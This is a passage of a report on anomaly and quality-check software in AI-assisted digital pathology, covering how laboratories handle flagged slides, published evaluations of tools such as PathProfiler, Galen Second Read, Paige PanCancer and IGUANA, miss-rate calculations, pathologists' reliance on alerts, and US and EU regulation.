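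The tests of tissue detectors described so far used natural anomalies, ordinary image faults or tissue from elsewhere, so they do not give a detection rate for deliberate pixel changes. Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis detector in 2018 for both unfamiliar images and deliberate attacks. Oh and colleagues did not test it against attacks, so their results do not show how well it would work against someone trying to avoid detection.

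A defence tested only against random changes could look much safer than it is. In Irmakci and colleagues' contamination experiment, for example, the ten most influential bladder patches did far more harm than randomly chosen ones.

The usual defence is to include deliberately altered images in the diagnostic model's training. This generally makes the model more resistant to the kinds of change it was trained on, but it gives less protection against others and can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. A laboratory can also have the scanner add a digital signature to each image, so that software can check before diagnosis that nobody has changed even one pixel since the scan.

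## What a laboratory does with a flagged slide

The right response to a flag depends on its cause. A blurred slide may need only another scan, but rescanning a slide with an unfamiliar tumour would delay the diagnosis. The table gives a reasonable first response to each problem.

| Suspected problem | First response | AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Blur or stripes from the scanner | Clean the glass and rescan | Run again |
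| Air bubble | Replace the cover glass and rescan | Run again |
| Fold or uneven slice | Cut and stain a new slice | Run again |
| Pale stain | Restain | Run again |
| Wrong stain or organ | Correct the record or choose another model | Withhold |
| Tissue from another patient | Compare with the patient's other slides | Withhold |
| Unfamiliar tissue | Ask a pathologist, then a specialist if needed | Withhold |

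Unlike a rescan, recutting uses up part of the block. The new slice also comes from slightly deeper in the tissue, so it may not include a lesion of only a few glands. The laboratory should therefore keep the original slide. Recutting cannot repair poor fixation, which affects the whole block.

Some products withhold results for unsuitable slides. A clearance summary from the FDA (2025), the US medical-device regulator, describes Galen Second Read, which looks for prostate cancer in biopsies that a pathologist has called benign. The software first measures how much tissue the image contains and how much of it is blurred. It calculates a cancer score only if both are within set ranges. The summary gives no rejection rate. A laboratory using such a check must make sure pathologists do not mistake a missing result for a negative one.

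Sometimes a laboratory's records are enough to exclude a slide. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a plan for testing a prostate model, removed 42 entries from its datasets because the records listed a stain other than H&E. Accuracy measured after such exclusions applies only to hospitals that exclude the same kinds of slides.

A laboratory can also move flagged cases up the queue. If 20 of 100 waiting cases are flagged, putting them first changes their average position from 50.5 to 10.5. The other 80 drop to an average of 60.5, so a patient whose serious disease the detector missed waits longer. Unusual slides are also not always urgent. A rare benign growth may get a high anomaly score and a common cancer in the normal pool a low one, so a laboratory that wants to put urgent cases first also needs a model that looks for cancer.

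### Showing the cause and the location

A single anomaly score does not distinguish a tissue fold from a rare tumour. A laboratory can separate the two by checking slide quality first, then running the anomaly detector on the slides that pass. The alert should show which check raised it, so that a technician can deal with preparation faults and a pathologist can review possible disease.

A heatmap colours the areas with high anomaly scores, which saves the pathologist from searching thousands of patches for a small lesion. It does not show why an area scored high, and it adds little when the problem affects the whole slide, as poor fixation does. It can also draw attention to the wrong area.

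*Using artificial intelligence to prioritize pathology samples* (Rienda, Vale and colleagues, 2024) describes a correct alert that pointed to the wrong place. The alert came from a test version of Paige PanCancer, which looks for invasive cancer in 16 types of tissue and marks a single suspicious point instead of drawing a heatmap. The tool flagged a slide from a prostate that pathologists had reported as free of cancer after radiotherapy. Additional stains then revealed a tumour about 1 millimetre across, but the tool had marked benign glands elsewhere on the slide. A pathologist who checked only that point could have dismissed the alert.

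The test used 62 archived cases, half biopsies and half larger surgical specimens. Paige PanCancer found 32 of 34 cancers and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 28 cases. Two of the false alarms were on poorly fixed tissue, a problem that a separate quality check might have identified. One of the two missed cancers was in the thyroid, a tissue the tool is not intended for.

MedPath's *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation to Paige's AI-Powered PanCancer Detect* reports that the product has since received a status that is meant to speed up its development and review but does not permit its sale.

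### Quality checks in working laboratories

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow* (Browning, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week run of PathProfiler in an Oxford hospital in 2023. The software gave each new urology slide a usability score from 0 to 1 and flagged those that scored 0.4 or below. Staff then cleaned and rescanned the flagged slides. A pathologist also judged how serious each problem was.

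| Pathologist's assessment | All flagged slides | Flagged prostate biopsies | Flagged surgical specimens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant problem | 41 | 3 | 39 |
| Minor problem | 26 | 9 | 10 |
| Severe problem | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 26 | 49 |

The first column also includes eight slides of other kinds. Of the 1,254 slides it analysed, PathProfiler flagged 6.6% and caught a severe problem in 1.3%. The researchers did not measure how many poor slides it missed.

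PathProfiler was trained on prostate slides, mostly biopsies, which probably explains why it did much better on biopsies than on surgical specimens, where about 80% of its flags were false alarms. Unfamiliar tissue can therefore cause errors in the quality check as well as in the diagnostic model. On one bladder slide, for example, the low score probably came from inflammation and heat damage during surgery, not from a fault in the image.

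Rescanning worked well for prostate biopsies. It raised the scores of all 26 flagged slides, 19 after one rescan and the other seven after a second. Flagged prostate cases spent an average of 64.0 hours in the laboratory, and unflagged cases spent 64.1. But the comparison included only 13 flagged cases, so the study could have missed a delay of several hours.

Browning and colleagues suggest lowering the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.2 to reduce unnecessary checks. However, prostate slides with severe problems scored 0.2 on average, which means many could score above the new cutoff and pass.

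Other laboratories report different rates, partly because they count different things. In *An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology*, pathologists asked for rescans of 29 slides out of 20,635 in a month, or 0.14%. That is about a ninth of the share of slides with severe problems in Oxford. Pathologists may put up with a poor image or look at the glass slide instead of reporting the fault.

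Pathologists can also overlook blur. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* describes software that looks for signs of a DNA-repair defect in bowel cancer. Its quality check sent 3% of slides in one collection and 2% in another for rescanning because of blur that pathologists had not noticed. It discarded a further 5% and 2% because they contained less than 6 square millimetres of tumour.

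Automated checks should be fast enough for routine use. In *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, a laboratory processed 544 archived slides, a full day's biopsies, at a median of 24 seconds each. At that rate, one computer would need about 3.6 hours for all of them.

These studies tested checks for image quality or for too little tumour. No published prospective study appears to have tested an anomaly detector that flags unfamiliar disease to pathologists during routine work. Estimates of the benefits and extra work of such a system therefore still come from archived slides.

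### Reading every slide or reporting some automatically

A laboratory can use a detector as an aid while a pathologist reads every slide, so the pathologist can still notice a disease that the detector missed. It can also use the detector to select which slides the AI may report alone, in which case nobody reviews those slides.

Suppose a share π of biopsies contains serious disease, the detector misses a share m of it, and a pathologist misses a share q when there is no flag. Also suppose that these errors are independent, that pathologists recognise every serious disease once it is flagged, and that the AI misdiagnoses every serious case the detector lets through. The share of all biopsies with a missed serious disease is then

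πm without a pathologist, and πmq with one.

If the laboratory accepts no more than a share T, the detector's miss rate can be at most T/π without a pathologist and T/(πq) with one.

The *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* provides values for π. Its figure of 0.64% for cancers and precancerous changes excludes 116 adenomas, and including them raises the figure to 2.5%. The next table assumes that the laboratory accepts one missed case in 10,000 biopsies and that pathologists miss 2% of serious disease.

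| Serious disease | Share of biopsies | Tolerable miss rate, AI reports alone | Tolerable miss rate, pathologist reads all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adenomas | 0.64% | 1.6% | 78% |
| With adenomas | 2.5% | 0.4% | 20% |

A detector that missed 78% of serious cases would help little as an aid, but it would do no direct harm if pathologists read slides as carefully as they would without it. The two uses differ less than they appear to in the table, because pathologists and detectors both tend to miss subtle disease.

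A laboratory would need a long time to prove that a detector is safe enough to let the AI report alone. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1.6% of serious cases, it would need to test about 190 such cases with no misses. The audited hospital saw 40 in 18 months, so collecting 190 would take it about seven years.

#### What a colon model would have missed

*Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines IGUANA, a model that classifies colon biopsies as normal or abnormal and is meant to let laboratories report the normal ones without a pathologist. IGUANA had an AUROC of 0.98 on 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients, but it classified 220 abnormal slides from 164 patients as normal.

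Only 6 of the 218 missed slides available for review were of poor quality, so a check for blur and folds would have caught few of them. The missed slides included 11 of collagenous colitis and 3 of spirochaetosis. The Berlin anomaly detector also performed poorly on both diseases, so adding it would probably not have fixed these misses.

Clinicians judged the likely harm in the 129 patients for whom IGUANA had analysed every biopsy.

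| Likely harm | Patients |
|---|---|
| None | 114 |
| Minimal | 10 |
| Minor | 3 |
| Moderate | 1 |
| Major | 1 |

Most errors would have caused no harm, often because another biopsy showed the disease or because doctors had already removed a low-risk polyp. Still, 15 of the 2,080 patients (0.7%) would have come to some harm. The true number could be higher, because the team could not assess the remaining patients with missed slides in the same way.

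In one of its errors, IGUANA marked a small area of precancerous tissue on its map of the slide but classified the whole slide as normal because the rest looked healthy. A pathologist using the map could have noticed the marked area, but an automatic system would have reported the slide as normal without anyone checking the map.

#### Request forms as a second check

The researchers who ran the duodenal audit are developing software to report normal and coeliac biopsies and pass the rest to a pathologist. Some of them helped build an earlier model. *Multiple-instance-learning-based detection of coeliac disease in histological whole-slide images* (Denholm, Schreiber and colleagues, 2022) reports its results on slides from a new hospital and scanner. The model correctly classified all 17 normal slides and 15 of 17 coeliac slides. The test included no other diseases, so it cannot show whether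 the model would send a lymphoma to a pathologist.

As an extra safeguard, the audit searched the request form for terms that should exclude a biopsy from automatic reporting, such as gastrointestinal bleeding, jaundice, a mass, a previous cancer or a transplant. Because this check uses the patient's history instead of the image, it could catch a disease that looks almost normal on the slide.

However, checking the form for these words works only if doctors fill it in. Of 227 patients whose biopsies showed only an excess of immune cells, 23 had forms with no clinical information. The words for giardiasis, a parasitic infection, included anaemia, weight loss and abdominal pain, which are also common reasons to test for coeliac disease. The audit does not report how many serious cases the check would have caught, or how many ordinary biopsies it would have held back.

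### How pathologists respond to alerts

Frequent false alarms add work and may make staff less likely to take later alerts seriously. In Oxford, laboratory staff said PathProfiler created extra work on slides with no real problem, but both staff members surveyed wanted to use it again.

Galen Second Read flags a much larger share of cancer-free cases than of cancer-free slides. In a study of 347 cases that pathologists had first called benign, it flagged 8.4% of cancer-free slides, but it flagged at least one slide in 53% of cancer-free cases. If errors on different slides were independent, cases of eight or nine slides would be flagged at about this rate. A laboratory should therefore count false alarms per case when it plans staffing.

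A second study measured how pathologists react to Galen's alerts. Twelve pathologists read slides with and without the software, at least two weeks apart. Without it, they missed 113 positive readings, which included cancers and suspicious glands. With the alerts, they corrected 41 of these but changed 36 correct benign readings to wrong ones.

The effect varied between pathologists. Two had each missed nine positive slides. One corrected eight but also changed 11 of 86 correct benign readings, while the other corrected only one and changed none of 85. The first may have trusted the software too much and the second too little. The FDA summary does not report how many of the missed slides Galen flagged, so some may have stayed uncorrected because it did not flag them.

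About half the slides in this study were positive, which makes the ratio of corrected misses to new false positives look better than it would in routine work. If pathologists called 1,000 slides benign and 10 of those slides contained a missed cancer, alerts at the same rates would correct about 4 of the misses and turn about 35 correct readings into false positives. The FDA notes that additional stains can help pathologists avoid such false positives, but these stains add cost and delay.

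Pathologists might also read unflagged slides less carefully. Suppose a pathologist working alone misses 2% of serious cases. A detector flags 90% of all serious cases, and the pathologist recognises every one it flags. If the pathologist still misses 2% of the unflagged serious cases, the overall miss rate falls to 0.2%. If over-reliance on the detector raises the miss rate among those unflagged cases to 20%, the overall rate returns to 2%, and any further increase would leave patients worse off than without the detector.

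Neither the Oxford trial nor the Galen studies measured whether pathologists become less attentive after weeks of false alarms or reassuring results. A laboratory could test this by adding known anomalous slides to routine work, some flagged and some not, and checking how often pathologists find them.

### US and EU rules

US regulations treat this kind of pathology software as an aid. The information it provides should "assist the user in determining a pathology diagnosis", according to the definition quoted in Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™*, an online copy of that product's regulatory details. A system that issued reports without a pathologist would not fit this definition and would probably need separate authorisation.

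The FDA's clearance limits Galen to H&E-stained prostate needle biopsies preserved in formalin and wax, and scanned on a particular Philips scanner. Laboratories must not use it to rule out cancer or replace a pathologist's review. After release, the manufacturer must report harm related to the device and correct faults, and may need a new clearance if it changes the software. The FDA's updated quality-system rules for manufacturers took effect in February 2026.

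In the EU, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation has applied to diagnostic software since May 2022, with longer transition periods for some older products. Manufacturers must state the intended use and known limits, provide evidence of performance and monitor the product after sale.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices. Developers must make these systems robust to errors, allow people to override them, and help users recognise the risk of relying too much on the output. As of October 2026, these requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. Neither the US nor the EU rules specifically require an anomaly detector, but one could help a manufacturer enforce a device's stated limits of use.

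Laboratories also need their own monitoring. The duodenal audit suggests comparing the software's results with the expected mix of diagnoses. The audited hospital received about 347 biopsies a month, of which about 256 should be normal. If only chance were at work, the monthly count of normal biopsies would usually fall between 240 and 272, so a count outside that range should prompt a check of the software, the scanner and the mix of patients.

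This would reveal a large change but not a few missed cancers. The hospital would expect only about two cancers or precancerous changes a month, excluding adenomas, and missing one would barely change the number of normal results. A pathologist who reread a random 5% of automatically reported biopsies would find only about one in 20 missed cases. The laboratory would also have to check whether patients with normal reports were later diagnosed with cancer.
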